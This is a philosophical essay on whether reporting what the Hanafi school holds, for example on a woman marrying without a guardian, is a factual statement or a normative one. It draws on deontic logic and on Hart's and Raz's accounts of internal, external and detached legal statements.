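# Does naming a school turn a question of right into a question of fact? "What does the Hanafi school hold?"

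## The claim that naming a school makes the question factual

Islamic law sorts human acts into classes such as obligatory, recommended, permitted, disliked and forbidden, and contracts into valid and invalid. Sunni Islam, the larger of Islam's two main branches, has four large schools of law. One of their oldest disagreements is whether an adult woman may contract her own marriage without a guardian. Hanafi jurists hold that such a marriage is valid, while Shafi'i jurists hold that it is void.

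After centuries of argument, believers still disagree about "Is it valid?" "What does the Hanafi school hold?" seems to be a different kind of question, with an answer that anyone can look up. The difference matters to people who have to say something about religious law but would rather not rule on religion, such as a secular judge or the developer of a chatbot with Muslim users. They would like the second question to be a question of fact.

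### Schools, muftis and guardians

A school (madhhab) is a tradition of Islamic law with its own founder, texts and methods. The four large Sunni schools, Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, are named after Abu Hanifa, Malik, al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, who lived in the eighth and ninth centuries. Their jurists draw on the same materials, chiefly the Qur'an, reports of what the Prophet said and did (hadith), scholarly consensus and analogy. But their methods differ, and Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) point out in *IslamicLegalBench* that different methods can yield different rulings from the same texts. A ruling is the legal or moral classification of an act, such as obligatory, permitted, forbidden or void.

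Most Muslims leave the derivation of rulings to a mujtahid, a jurist qualified to go to the sources independently. SeekersGuidance's *What if It Turns Out in the Hereafter That We Followed False Opinions?* (2012) gives a severe form of the traditional view, in which an unqualified person who takes a ruling straight from the Qur'an and the Prophet's example, without relying on a qualified jurist of one of the four schools, sins even if the ruling is correct. A believer who relies on jurists without weighing the proofs is a lay follower (muqallid). The lay follower takes practical questions to a mufti, a jurist who answers questions about religious law, and the mufti's answer is a fatwa. Nobody can enforce a fatwa as such, so the questioner chooses whether to act on it.

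The guardian (wali) in a marriage is usually the bride's father. In *Marriage Without a Guardian According to the Ḥanafī Madhhab*, Sadique explains that in his absence the role passes to her grandfather or other male-line relatives, or to a magistrate if there are none. He adds that the guardian's role is to make sure she marries someone compatible. Malik, al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal all required a guardian. According to the comparative account *Matrimonial Guardianship*, in the three schools named after them, a sane adult woman who has been married before cannot marry without her guardian's permission, and he cannot marry her off without her consent. The guardian has even more authority over a woman who has never been married.

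Abu Hanifa let an adult woman conclude her own marriage contract, though not every early Hanafi authority agreed with him. Hafeez (2022), in *An Emphatic Scrutiny of the Ḥanafī Juristic Approach*, stresses two provisos that short summaries tend to omit. The husband must be a suitable match for her (kafa'a), and the dower, the payment he owes her under the contract, must be at least what is customary for a woman in her position. If she chooses an unsuitable husband, her guardian can ask a judge to annul the marriage, unless she is already pregnant. The guardian remains an adviser, and Hanafi jurists commend a woman for marrying with his agreement. It is therefore fair to summarize the Hanafi position as "valid", but the rule has conditions.

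According to Hafeez's account of the law, a void marriage has none of the effects of a marriage. The spouses do not inherit from each other, the wife has no claim to maintenance or dower, the law does not recognise the husband as father of the children, and the couple can face an accusation of adultery. A woman who asks whether her marriage is valid is asking about all of this and, if she is a believer, about how she stands before God.

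Even with so much at stake, the schools do not treat one another as heretical, because jurists accept that their own conclusions could be mistaken. Abu Amina Elias (2012), in *Nasafi on Ikhtilaf*, translates a maxim that the later jurist Ibn Hajar al-Haytami attributed to al-Nasafi: on secondary questions of law, we must say that our way is correct but could be mistaken, and that our opponents' way is mistaken but could be correct. ‘Awwāmah, in *Clarifying the Maxim*, reads it as a statement about evidence. A mujtahid who has done all the work a question demands ends with a strong presumption in favour of his own answer and a small chance of error. He knows that the jurist who disagrees with him has done the same work and has an equally strong presumption in favour of the opposing answer.

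Al-Nasafi's maxim supports respect for the other schools and lets a lay follower rely on any of the four founders, but it does not make contradictory rulings true together. A Shafi'i jurist who accepts it still thinks that the Hanafi bride's marriage is void, though he accepts that he could be wrong. People who call the four schools "equally valid" often blur the difference between a ruling that may be followed and one that is true. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase, which is accurate as a description of which schools a Sunni may follow.

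### The claim at its strongest

Philosophers use "normative" for statements of what someone ought to do or may do, or of which acts are right, good or valid, and "descriptive" for statements of how things are. The two are easy to confuse because the norms people hold are also part of how things are. "Many Victorians thought duelling dishonourable" is a descriptive claim about Victorians. Letters and newspapers can provide evidence for or against it, and a reader can accept it without having an opinion about duels.

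If an atheist historian and a practising Hanafi jurist are asked what the Hanafi school holds about an adult woman who marries without a guardian, they will find the same rule, with the same provisos, in the same manuals and give the same answer. If one of them gets it wrong, the other can point to the passage. A Shafi'i scholar, who regards the marriage as void, will agree with them both about what the Hanafi school holds. But if the three are asked whether the marriage is valid, the Hanafi will say yes, the Shafi'i will say no, and the historian will ask which country's law applies. The woman, her husband and the contract are the same in both cases, so it is reasonable to attribute the difference to naming the school.

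The logic supports this claim. A marriage cannot be both valid and void under one law. But it is true both that the Hanafi school holds the marriage valid and that the Shafi'i school holds it void, and neither fact is a reason to doubt the other.

History also supports the claim. Muslim jurists have long reported the views of schools they did not follow, and they made a discipline of it (ilm al-khilaf, the study of jurists' differences). In *Bidayat al-Mujtahid*, one of the best-known works in that discipline, Ibn Rushd set out the positions of the other schools although he was a Maliki judge. Complete outsiders could report a school's views too. Charles Hamilton translated al-Marghinani's *The Hedaya, or Guide*, a twelfth-century Hanafi manual, into English and dedicated the translation to Warren Hastings, the first British governor-general of Bengal. The fact that Hamilton was not a Hanafi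 does not settle whether he translated it well.

Abdelaal and colleagues built the same contrast into a test of AI systems. In 820 of their multiple-choice questions, they name a school and accept only one answer. For example, when asked for the Shafi'i position on praying the five daily prayers in congregation, a system must choose "communal obligation" rather than the Maliki answer (recommended) or the Hanbali one (an obligation on each individual). In another 800 questions, they ask for the ruling on a topic without naming a school. The four options are the rulings of the four schools, and all four count as correct, so the choice shows only which school the system leans towards.

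Muftis move between saying what a school holds and saying what is right, sometimes within a single reply. In Shleibak (2010), *Is it true that according to the hanafi madhab a woman does...*, the questioner asked about the Hanafi school, but the reply opens with what is right, declaring a guardian imperative and citing the Prophet's words that a marriage without one is invalid. In Islamweb's *The Hanafi School and the issue of Wali*, the questioner had heard conflicting things and asked for "the correct answer", but the reply opens with what the Hanafi school holds. Both muftis may have had good reasons, but a reader who took either opening as an answer to the question asked would form a false belief, about the Hanafi school in the first case and about the mufti's own view in the second.

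### Three claims in one

The claim that naming a school makes the question factual combines three claims: that a speaker who names the school no longer takes sides on the ruling, that evidence settles the answer, and that the answer no longer tells anyone what to do. People who say that naming the school makes the question factual tend to have one of these in mind and assume the other two without argument.

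Institutions worry about taking sides, and at least one AI company has written a policy about it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, says that an accurate answer inside a framework is not deceptive where the context makes the framework clear. For example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, and the user can still ask for Claude's own view of that. The same reasoning applies to a question about Hanafi law, but it shows only that a speaker can report a position without endorsing it. Many speakers do endorse the position they report. An essayist on New Age Islam explains the Hanafi position on guardians in order to argue for it against the other three schools, and readers can check the summary just as well. Even a member of a school doesn't necessarily endorse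 its position when reporting it. ‘Awwāmah quotes the Hanafi jurist al-Tahtawi, who held that a lay follower repeating the maxim about "our" school being correct is only relaying the founder's attitude and need not believe that the other founders erred.

The claim is strongest on evidence, because the evidence for what a school holds counts for everybody. Even an atheist, who has no reason to treat a hadith as proof of what is right, has good reason to treat a Hanafi manual as proof of what Hanafis taught. But believers think that evidence bears on "Is it valid?" too, which the usual way of putting the claim overlooks. Shleibak cites hadith because he takes it to prove his answer. Hanafi jurists read the same texts differently. An answer on IslamQA, a site that collects fatwas, accepts the report "no marriage without a guardian" as authentic and explains that Hanafis take it to mean that such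 a marriage is improper but still legally binding.

That common footing is also why a report can be plainly wrong. Hafeez argues from the Hanafi books that the Pakistani courts announced the Hanafi rule but left out both of its provisos. That footing is missing, however, where the school's own authorities disagree or its books don't address the question. A historian with no stake in the matter is then no better off than a committed Hanafi, because neutrality doesn't fill a gap in the texts. Nor does partisanship show that a question is open, since the New Age Islam essayist is partisan about one that the evidence largely settles.

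The idea that the answer no longer tells anyone what to do is the weakest of the three. It is true of some reports. Hafeez records that a slave's marriage was valid if the master consented, and that guides no one's conduct today, whether a historian or an apologist mentions it. But the idea is false when a report reaches someone who has already decided to follow the school. In *Divorced woman marrying without her guardian’s approval*, al-Kawthari received a question in the form that should make it factual: "What is the ruling in the Hanafi School" about a woman who marries without her guardian's permission? He replied that under the school's relied-upon position the marriage is valid if the husband is a suitable match. The questioner had also explained that the woman's parents opposed the man she wanted to marry, and had asked whether she could marry him anyway. If she follows the Hanafi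 school, al-Kawthari's reply gives her most of what she needs to decide, and it would have given her as much if the atheist historian had written it. SeekersGuidance describes a view on which a lay follower would sin by working the matter out for herself. A follower who accepts that view is supposed to act on what a qualified jurist of her school has held.

Anthropic's passage on tarot is consistent with this. Anthropic advises care when answering within a framework could do harm, as with alternative medicine, mainly to avoid that harm and less for the sake of honesty. A speaker who hasn't endorsed a ruling at all can still have some responsibility for what the listener does with it.

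A report of a school's ruling can also fail to give a questioner the guidance he wants. In *Can a Shafi‘i Woman Marry Without Her Guardian?*, Sedick replied to a Hanafi man who had married a twenty-year-old Shafi'i woman in Indonesia. She had agreed freely, and they had an imam, two witnesses and the full dower. Her father had cut off all contact, and they had not asked a religious authority to stand in for him. Sedick told the husband that the marriage was valid in the Hanafi school, so long as he was a suitable match, and invalid in the Shafi'i school. The historian in the library could accept both reports, but they did not settle what the couple should do. Sedick added that a marriage should be free of doubt, and that they should renew the contract as soon as possible at the Office of Religious Affairs, with an official acting as guardian. That advice was his own judgment about what they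 ought to do, and he could not have found it by looking up either school's ruling on their wedding.

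## What "according to the Hanafi school" does to a sentence

Sedick could report two schools' rulings on the couple's wedding before he gave any advice, because sentences about what people may or must do have two uses. The Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright (1963), in *Norms Language and Truth*, a chapter of *Norm and Action*, illustrates them with "You may park your car in front of my house." A householder who says this to a visitor may be giving permission, in which case the words are neither true nor false, like "Open the door." Or the householder may be telling the visitor what the parking regulations allow, in which case the words are true if such a regulation exists and false if it doesn't. A permission is a norm, and von Wright calls the proposition that a norm exists a norm-proposition.

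"Why?" also has two meanings here. If a driver asks why he may park there, the answer is that a regulation allows it. If he asks why the regulation exists, von Wright points out, the answer has to come from the aims of whoever made it. Both questions apply to the bride who marries without a guardian. Her marriage is valid in Hanafi law because Hanafi doctrine contains a rule making it valid. If someone asks why the doctrine contains that rule, Hanafi jurists will cite the Qur'an and hadith, and a Shafi'i jurist will start to object.

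Religious law differs from the parking example in one respect. Von Wright was confident that commands and permissions are neither true nor false, but he left moral norms out of the discussion, and believers generally think God's law makes "This marriage is valid" true or false. Even if they are right, "This marriage is valid" and "Hanafi doctrine counts this marriage as valid" are still different propositions, and one could be true while the other was false.

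### Four results

O(p) means "p ought to be done", and O_H(p) means "school H requires p". A school cannot require things as a person can, so "requires" here means that the school's doctrine contains the norm that p ought to be done. The notation is modelled on that of the legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, who used separate symbols for "ought" and for "obligatory according to x", where x is typically a legislator. Åqvist (2008), in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*, shows how to split "obligatory according to x" into the prefix "according to what x accepts" and an ordinary "ought". The same prefix can also go before a statement without an "ought", such as "the marriage is valid".

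In the guardian question, let p be "a guardian concludes the contract", and let "ought" mean what a couple must do for their marriage to be valid. Shafi'i doctrine requires p, so O_S(p) is true. Let P(not-p) mean "p may be left undone". Hanafi doctrine lets an adult woman marry without a guardian, subject to the provisos about a suitable husband and a proper dower, so P_H(not-p) is true.

**O_H(p) does not entail O(p).** If it did, and the same held for permissions and for every school, O_S(p) would prove that a guardian must conclude the contract, and P_H(not-p) would prove that the bride may marry without a guardian. Two true reports would then prove a contradiction. So the inference must fail for at least one of the schools, and since it has the same form for both, it is not logically valid for either.

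A believer can get from O_H(p) to O(p) by adding a premise, for example "I ought to do whatever the Hanafi school requires of me." But that premise is itself about what she ought to do, and an atheist can accept every report of Hanafi doctrine without accepting it. The inference from O(p) to O_H(p) fails too. A school can be mistaken, as al-Nasafi concedes in his maxim, so even if a guardian really is necessary, it does not follow that Hanafi doctrine requires one.

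**Naming the school makes conflicting rulings compatible.** O(p) and P(not-p) contradict each other, but O_S(p) and P_H(not-p) are both true because they describe different bodies of doctrine. The schools still disagree, since their dispute is about the sentence without the prefix.

Logicians disagree about whether the school is part of the sentence's meaning. For Alchourrón and Bulygin, a norm-proposition refers to a particular system. Hilpinen (2006), in *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*, argues that context supplies the system, roughly as it determines which day "today" refers to. On his view, "A guardian must conclude the contract" expresses one proposition, which is true relative to Shafi'i doctrine and false relative to Hanafi doctrine. The two rulings are compatible on either account, but on Hilpinen's, the link to the school can easily be lost when someone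 repeats the sentence elsewhere.

**Saying that a school does not forbid an act can mean two things.** In von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1963), a later chapter of the same book, "You ought not to open the window" can forbid opening the window, permit leaving it shut, or report that nobody has given an order to open it. "The Hanafi school does not forbid it" is similarly ambiguous. It may mean that Hanafi doctrine contains a ruling that permits the act, or only that it contains no ruling that forbids it. Alchourrón and Bulygin call the first a strong permission and the second a weak one, terms that Åqvist sets out formally.

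The Hanafi position on guardians is a strong permission, because the manuals discuss marriage without a guardian and hold it valid. But Al-Marghinani's twelfth-century manual contains no rule against marrying by video call, and a reader who inferred that the Hanafi school permits it would be treating silence as a ruling. The manual's general rules on contracts may cover the case, but somebody would have to argue that they do. If a judge asks an expert whether the school forbids such a marriage, "no" could be true and still mislead the court into thinking that the school has permitted it.

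Silence amounts to permission only if the school has a closing rule, such as "whatever we do not forbid, we permit." Criminal law in many countries has something close to this, since courts may punish only what the law already forbids. But a closing rule is also a norm, so we need evidence that the school accepts it. A school could just as consistently adopt the opposite default for contracts, treating a contract as void unless it meets every condition on a list.

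**A system can have gaps and conflicts.** A school has a gap where its doctrine neither forbids an act nor contains a ruling that permits it. If the gap concerns whether a marriage is valid, "The school holds the marriage valid" and "The school holds it void" are both false, so a reporter who has to choose between them cannot give a true answer.

A conflict is a case where O_H(p) and O_H(not-p) are both true. In the usual logic of "ought", O(p) rules out O(not-p). Alchourrón and Bulygin denied that this holds for norm-propositions because, as Hilpinen reports, a legislator can issue two incompatible norms. Von Wright thought that if I tell someone to shut the window and leave it open, I have not commanded anything, because a command expresses a will to make someone do something and nobody can be made to do both. That may be right for one person giving one order, but Hanafi doctrine comes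 from many jurists over many centuries and does not express a single will. Early Hanafi authorities disagreed about this very marriage.

Conflicts also interfere with deduction, which most reports need. A manual gives a rule for adult women, and a reporter has to apply it to one twenty-year-old. This is why Åqvist can read the prefix as "it follows from what x accepts that". But in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if a school required both p and not-p, we could prove that it required anything at all. A reporter who finds a conflict therefore has to decide which opinion ranks higher before deducing anything further, or report both and stop.

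### Quotation, description and translation

This leaves open what "ought" means inside a report. Carpentier's *Legal Statements* discusses an answer borrowed from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who wrote of an "ought" in inverted commas. On this reading, the speaker only quotes the word. "According to Hanafi doctrine, a woman may conclude her own marriage" would then mean that the doctrine means the same as the words "a woman may conclude her own marriage".

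The quotation reading explains why an atheist historian can report Hanafi law without endorsing it. It is less convincing when the reporter applies a rule to a particular case. Sedick told a husband that his marriage was valid in the Hanafi school if he was a suitable match, and no manual contains a sentence about that man. Sedick had to understand the rule to say this, which he would not have needed to do if he were only quoting it.

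The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen rejected the quotation reading when the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart put it to him at Berkeley. Kelsen thought a legal scholar's statements are both descriptions and genuine ought-statements, a combination known as the "descriptive ought". Carpentier explains that this followed from Kelsen's view that a norm exists only if it is valid, and is valid only if people ought to do what it prescribes. On that view, anyone who describes an existing norm is describing an "ought", rather than the fact that a parliament passed a statute.

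Hart then suggested an analogy with an interpreter. A German officer in a prisoner-of-war camp orders English-speaking prisoners to stand up, and an interpreter says "Stand up!" The interpreter uses the words rather than merely quoting them, but he isn't giving the order himself. Hamilton was in a similar position when he put al-Marghinani's rules into English.

Bulygin objected that translations do not describe what they translate. "Stand up!" would describe the officer's order only if it meant "The officer said 'Stand up'", which is the quotation reading Kelsen had refused. The objection seems right and also applies to Hamilton. We can ask whether his English is faithful to the Arabic, but none of the rules he translated is a statement that Hanafis accept it. A reader has to learn that from elsewhere in the book.

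The prefix that Åqvist describes avoids both problems. "Ought" keeps its ordinary meaning after the prefix, so the speaker is not quoting, and the whole sentence is true or false, unlike the command "Stand up!" The speaker doesn't assert the part that follows the prefix. For example, someone can say "According to the forecast, it will rain" without believing that it will.

Kelsen could reply that this still leaves open what it is for the norm to exist, but his difficulty depends on his demanding notion of validity. Carpentier notes that on a weaker notion, a norm is valid if it belongs to a given system, and one can say that it belongs without being committed to following it. The historian needs only this to say that Hanafi doctrine contains the rule on guardians. Joseph Raz responds to Kelsen's problem differently, with a theory of detached statements, which are made from a point of view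 that the speaker need not share.

### How a report comes to sound like a ruling

People seldom repeat the prefix in every sentence. A mufti might begin "In the Hanafi school" and then say that the woman's marriage is valid, that she inherits from her husband and that he owes her the dower. His listeners will understand all three statements as Hanafi law. But if a listener forwards only the statement about inheritance to a cousin, the cousin will read it as an unqualified ruling. If Hilpinen is right that the context supplies the system, the forwarded sentence is no longer tied to the Hanafi school, even though its wording hasn't changed.

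A speaker can also keep the prefix and still make a demand. Von Wright observes that the same words can remind someone of an order and give it again. A Shafi'i father who tells his daughter "Our school requires a guardian" is correctly stating Shafi'i doctrine and probably also telling her not to marry without him.

A listener may reasonably hear an endorsement even when the speaker intends only to inform. Wieczorkowski's *Towards a Hybrid Theory of Legal Statements* argues that a statement such as "It is the law that capital punishment is prohibited" expresses a belief about the law and also conveys a motivating attitude towards what the law is. The attitude is conveyed by what Paul Grice called a generalized conversational implicature, a suggestion that a form of words carries unless the circumstances are unusual. Wieczorkowski is writing about law in general, and connects this suggestion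 with the purpose of guiding action, so his account probably fits a mufti answering a worried bride better than a lecturer comparing the four schools. If she asks whether she may marry and the mufti replies "The Hanafi school holds it valid", she will naturally suppose that he thinks she can rely on this. He could add "but I advise you not to" without contradicting himself, which suggests that the sentence's meaning doesn't include the endorsement.

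For some listeners, the difference between a report and a ruling has little practical effect. Hilpinen discusses Hans Kamp's point that if someone with authority tells me I may do something, the words either create the permission or truly report an existing one, and I may go ahead either way. This reasoning works for a woman who already follows the Hanafi school, but not for Sedick's couple, because the wife was a Shafi'i.

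The logic of the prefix separates the report from the ruling and lets reports about different schools be true together. But a report is true or false only if H has a determinate content, which logic cannot supply. A driver can look up a parking regulation because an authority issued it in a fixed form, whereas no legislature enacted Hanafi doctrine. On Hilpinen's account, authoritative utterances identify a system of norms, so somebody has to decide whose utterances count as authoritative for the Hanafi school. O_H(p) may be true if "H" means whatever Abu Hanifa himself taught, but false if it means the position that later Hanafi jurists relied on when they gave fatwas.

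## Whether the speaker endorses the ruling: internal, external and detached statements

When a Hanafi judge tells a bride "Your marriage is valid", he is applying a rule that he accepts. An atheist historian who has read the same manuals might tell her the same thing, because he knows that she follows the Hanafi school and wants an answer. He has not endorsed Hanafi law, but it is hard to say that he has described it either, since his sentence is about her marriage and does not mention the school.

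### Hart's two points of view

Much of the literature on such statements starts from H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). In chapter 5, Hart imagines a gunman who threatens to shoot a man unless he hands over his money. If the man pays, we would say that he was obliged to, but not that he had an obligation to. "He was obliged to pay" is mainly about his beliefs and motives, whereas "He has an obligation to pay" applies a general rule to him by pointing out that his case falls under it.

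Some earlier theorists treated statements of obligation as predictions. To them, having a duty meant being likely to suffer for neglecting it. Hart replies that a man can have a duty to report for military service even if he has bribed the court and nobody will ever punish him, and that it is not contradictory to say so. The predictive theory also leaves out why people punish. Those who accept a rule treat a breach as a reason to punish, not only as a sign that punishment is likely.

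People can therefore take two points of view on a rule. Members of a group who accept the rule and guide their conduct by it take the internal point of view, and an observer who does not accept it takes the external one. An internal statement applies a rule and expresses the speaker's acceptance of it, as the judge's words to the bride do. In an external statement, an observer reports that others follow or accept a rule.

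Carpentier separates two kinds of external statement in Hart's theory. Radical external statements describe behaviour, for example that drivers in a country stop at red lights, or that those who don't are likely to be fined. Such statements are typical of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of what it may do to him. Moderate external statements report that members of the group accept a rule, for example that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and criticise those who ignore it.

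A sociologist studying Hanafi marriages could report both what people do and which rules they accept, and one would not be a guide to the other. She might find that nearly every bride in a town marries with her father's agreement, and that everyone there accepts that a marriage without it would be valid. If she recorded only the behaviour, she would probably infer a rule that nobody there accepts.

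In a developed legal system, however, people need not accept each rule individually. According to Carpentier, it is enough that officials accept what Hart calls the rule of recognition, which sets the criteria for identifying valid rules. A tax regulation that meets those criteria is law even if hardly any taxpayer has heard of it. A moderate external statement about such a system reports that officials consider a rule binding because it meets the criteria.

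### An adviser who does not accept the law

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a case that does not fit Hart's scheme, and McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, quotes it in full. An Orthodox Jew who does not know his religion's law very well asks a Catholic friend who is an expert in it, "What should I do?" The friend tells him that he should do so and so. Both know that the friend is not saying what he thinks the man really ought to do.

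The friend's answer applies Rabbinical law to the man's case without expressing acceptance of that law. Hart says that a statement of obligation applies a general rule to a particular person, and the answer does this, but it is not an internal statement because the friend does not accept the law. Nor does it record behaviour, since it would be just as true if most Orthodox Jews neglected the rule. It is closer to a moderate external statement, but a report that Orthodox Jews accept certain rules is about Orthodox Jews, and the man asked about himself. He may know that his community accepts a large body of law and still not know what to do on Friday evening. If his circumstances are unusual, nobody may have formed a view about them, and the friend then has to apply the law rather than report anyone's opinion.

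A defender of Hart's scheme could say that the friend's answer is shorthand for "Orthodox Jews accept criteria under which you should do so and so." That may correctly explain when his answer is true, but it explains less well what he is doing by giving it, which is helping a friend decide.

In Raz's other example, he goes to a dinner party with a vegetarian friend and says to him, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz is telling his friend what ought to be done from a vegetarian's point of view. He is not a vegetarian himself. He does not believe that the meat gives anyone a reason to avoid the dish, and he is not saying that it gives his friend one. Another vegetarian at the table could use the same words to say what ought to be done, without limiting the claim to that point of view. The friend would understand the difference because he knows who eats meat.

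Raz calls his own remark a detached statement and the other vegetarian's a committed one. In a detached statement, the speaker claims that, from a certain point of view, a person ought to do something, without claiming that the point of view is correct. The speaker can still be wrong, because the dish may turn out to be tofu or the Catholic may have misread his sources. Carpentier describes detached statements as giving reasons for action, which seems at odds with what Raz says about the dinner. Perhaps the best way to reconcile them is that Raz gives his friend a fact that the friend will count as a reason.

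Detached statements differ from insincere ones. If a mufti has lost his faith but goes on answering questions as though he believed, he is making committed statements that he does not mean, and Carpentier says explicitly that these are not detached statements. The mufti misleads people about where he stands, whereas in both of Raz's examples the listener already knows where the speaker stands.

Raz needed the idea of a detached statement because he held two views that are hard to combine. Landay (2023), in *Why There is No Problem of Normative Legal Language*, reconstructs them as the view that social facts determine what the law is, whether or not the law is any good, and the view that words like "duty" and "ought" mean the same in law as in morality. Together they seem to imply that a lawyer makes a moral claim whenever she tells a client about a legal duty. Mullins (2017), in *Detachment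 and Deontic Language in Law*, gives the example of a lawyer who tells her client "you have an obligation not to provide an abortion" although she thinks that laws against abortion are wicked. On Raz's theory, she uses "obligation" in its ordinary sense, but from a point of view she does not share.

Raz also used the theory to address a puzzle in Kelsen, who held that nobody can consistently say that a norm is legally valid and morally invalid. For Raz, a person who says this is making a detached statement about law and a committed one about morality. Similarly, a Shafi'i scholar could tell a Hanafi couple that their marriage is valid, speaking from the point of view of their school, and add that he himself believes it is void. He would not be contradicting himself, though he would need to make clear which statement was detached and which expressed his own view.

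Hart accepted the idea of detached statements in two books of the early 1980s, somewhat reluctantly according to Carpentier. At one point he seems to have counted them as moderate external statements. Carpentier thinks this is a mistake, because a detached speaker adopts the internal point of view to guide someone, rather than merely reporting that others hold it.

Hart did not accept the rest of Raz's theory. Raz thought that a committed legal statement is a moral claim, and that a judge who applies the law for reasons of self-interest is therefore not quite sincere. Hart answered that a judge belongs to an institution with a settled practice of applying the laws that certain sources identify, and that she can accept this practice without thinking the laws morally binding. If Hart is right, a judge in a country whose family code follows Hanafi doctrine can make an internal statement about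 a marriage without believing that the doctrine is God's law.

### Whether detachment adds anything

Luís Duarte d'Almeida argued in 2011 that the notion of a detached statement cannot be made to work. As Landay sets it out, his argument concerns the assumption a detached speaker is supposed to adopt, that the law is justified and people ought to follow it.

Suppose the Catholic tells his Orthodox Jewish friend what he should do, on the assumption that Rabbinical law is justified. The friend would learn what the law requires. So would a scholar with a purely theoretical interest in the law, or someone who thinks that nobody should follow it. Since the answer is true or false whether or not the law is justified, there is no point in assuming that it is.

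The assumption would matter if it were the statement's whole content, for example if the friend said only that, on the Orthodox Jewish view, people should obey the Torah. But if an Orthodox Jew is by definition someone who believes this, the friend has told the man nothing. The man wants to know whether the Torah requires a particular act, and he can't know that just by being Orthodox. "The Torah requires it" answers his question without mentioning a point of view, and still gives him what he regards as a reason to act. Duarte d'Almeida concluded that detached statements are either pointless or uninformative.

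A defender of Raz could reply that a point of view includes what follows from a person's beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves. Raz imagined a "legal man" whose moral beliefs match the law exactly, who knows all the facts and has worked out every consequence. A comparable "Hanafi man" would know that a certain twenty-year-old may marry a certain man without her father, and she could learn something by hearing his view. The statement would then be informative again, but it would be true in exactly those cases where Hanafi doctrine counts the marriage as valid, so we could leave out the Hanafi man and state the norm-proposition.

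Landay doubts that a "legal man" is conceivable. He cites a case in which a steamboat passenger sued the owner after a thief stole valuables from his cabin. American precedents made innkeepers liable for thefts from guests' rooms but did not make railways liable for thefts from sleeping berths, and no rule covered steamboats. Even with perfect knowledge of the rules and the facts, the "legal man" could not have known whether to treat the boat as an inn or a train. This is a good reason to deny that every legal question has a detached answer, but it does not seem to be a reason to deny that some do. Landay considers this reply, though he thinks it leaves Raz with only a partial theory.

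Duarte d'Almeida also argued that Raz had no problem to solve, and ordinary speech supports him on this point. In Mullins's example, a baseball fan exclaims "It ought to be a walk" after the pitcher has thrown four balls. This is true because the rules of baseball award the batter a walk. Its truth does not depend on the fan's opinion of the rules, and we do not need a special theory to explain how he can say "ought" without making a moral claim. Mullins follows the standard account in linguistics, on which "ought" always means the same thing and context determines which rules it refers to. "Legally, Jack ought to pay Jill back" is true if the law requires it, whoever is speaking.

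Raz is still partly right, because people use such sentences in different ways. Mullins argues that a speaker who tells someone what she ought to do normally suggests that he accepts the rule himself, and Wieczorkowski argues much the same about statements of law. Linguists have found that people use words like "must" more often for rules they accept than for rules they merely report, which is one reason listeners assume acceptance unless something indicates otherwise. For Mullins, a statement is detached when the speaker explicitly cancels the suggestion of acceptance or the context clearly does.

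Landay points out that naming the law can also have the opposite effect. If a friend could have answered "Yes, you ought to file a tax return" but says "*Legally*, you ought to", the extra word suggests he has reservations. A Shafi'i who says "In the *Hanafi* school it's valid" can give the same impression. A reporter who names the school therefore cannot count on every listener taking him to be neutral. Some will hear approval and others disapproval, depending on what they already believe about him.

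*Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* discusses a test of R. M. Hare's that also counts against Raz. Hare thought an "ought" is moral only if anyone who uses it must share the attitude that goes with it. "You ought to keep your promise, but I don't accept that you should" sounds absurd, rather like "It's raining, but I don't believe it," whereas "Under Rabbinical law you ought to fast, but I don't accept that you should" sounds fine. By this test the Catholic's "ought" is not moral, contrary to Raz's view that the word has the same meaning in both settings. Raz's answer was that people can make detached moral judgements too, as he does at the dinner party.

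In *Raz on Detachment, Acceptance and Describability* (2007), Kevin Toh instead defends Hart against three of Raz's criticisms: that Hart cannot account for detached statements, that accepting a law always amounts to endorsing it morally, and that purely descriptive statements cannot give a satisfactory account of a practice governed by norms. Toh argues that Hart's theory, or one developed along the same lines, can answer all three. In later work that Carpentier describes, Toh treats moral statements as concerned with norms for guilt and impartial anger, which legal statements need not involve. On this view, a judge could accept a law without endorsing it morally.

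Detached statements would be less of a problem for Hart if a detached speaker simulated acceptance, reasoning as if he endorsed the rules. Mullins finds this plausible but does not argue for it. It fits the Catholic expert well, since he has to reason through Rabbinical law as a believer would before he can say anything useful. Hart would then need only his two points of view and people's ordinary ability to adopt one they do not hold.

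### McBride's conditional

McBride thinks that detached and committed statements do differ in content. He takes the committed statement "You ought to do this" to be unconditional and the detached one to be implicitly conditional. He considers two ways of writing the conditional. Here i means "you intend to act in accordance with the requirements of Orthodox Judaism", p means that you do the act in question, O means "ought", as before, and the arrow means "if ... then".

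The obvious version is i → O(p), which means that if you intend to act in accordance with Orthodox Judaism, you ought to do p. McBride calls this narrow-scope, because "ought" governs only the second half. He rejects it because anyone with the intention could infer O(p), and so acquire a duty simply by intending something. He calls this an illegitimate form of bootstrapping.

His own version is O(i → p), which means you ought to make it the case that, if you intend to act in accordance with Orthodox Judaism, you do p. This "ought" is wide-scope: it governs the whole conditional, so O(p) no longer follows from i. The man can comply either by doing p or, if he finds p abhorrent, by reconsidering his faith and giving up the intention.

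On the narrow-scope reading, "If you intend to be a serial killer, you ought to murder several people" would give anyone with that intention a duty to murder. The wide-scope reading avoids this, but it still seems strange that giving up the intention and carrying it out would satisfy the requirement equally well. McBride answers that other norms also apply. The norm against murder takes priority, so the person ought to comply by giving up the intention. A psychopath who cannot give it up ought to violate the wide-scope requirement by keeping the intention and killing nobody.

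The wide-scope "ought" comes from rationality, which requires our intentions to fit together. McBride admits that rationality strictly requires the Orthodox Jew only to intend p, since he has not been irrational if a militant Catholic physically stops him from doing it. McBride connects intending p with doing p through the principle that a person who intends to do something does it unless something prevents him. He also leaves open whether we have any reason to be rational, and quotes the philosopher John Broome, who finds it plausible that we do but could not find an argument for it.

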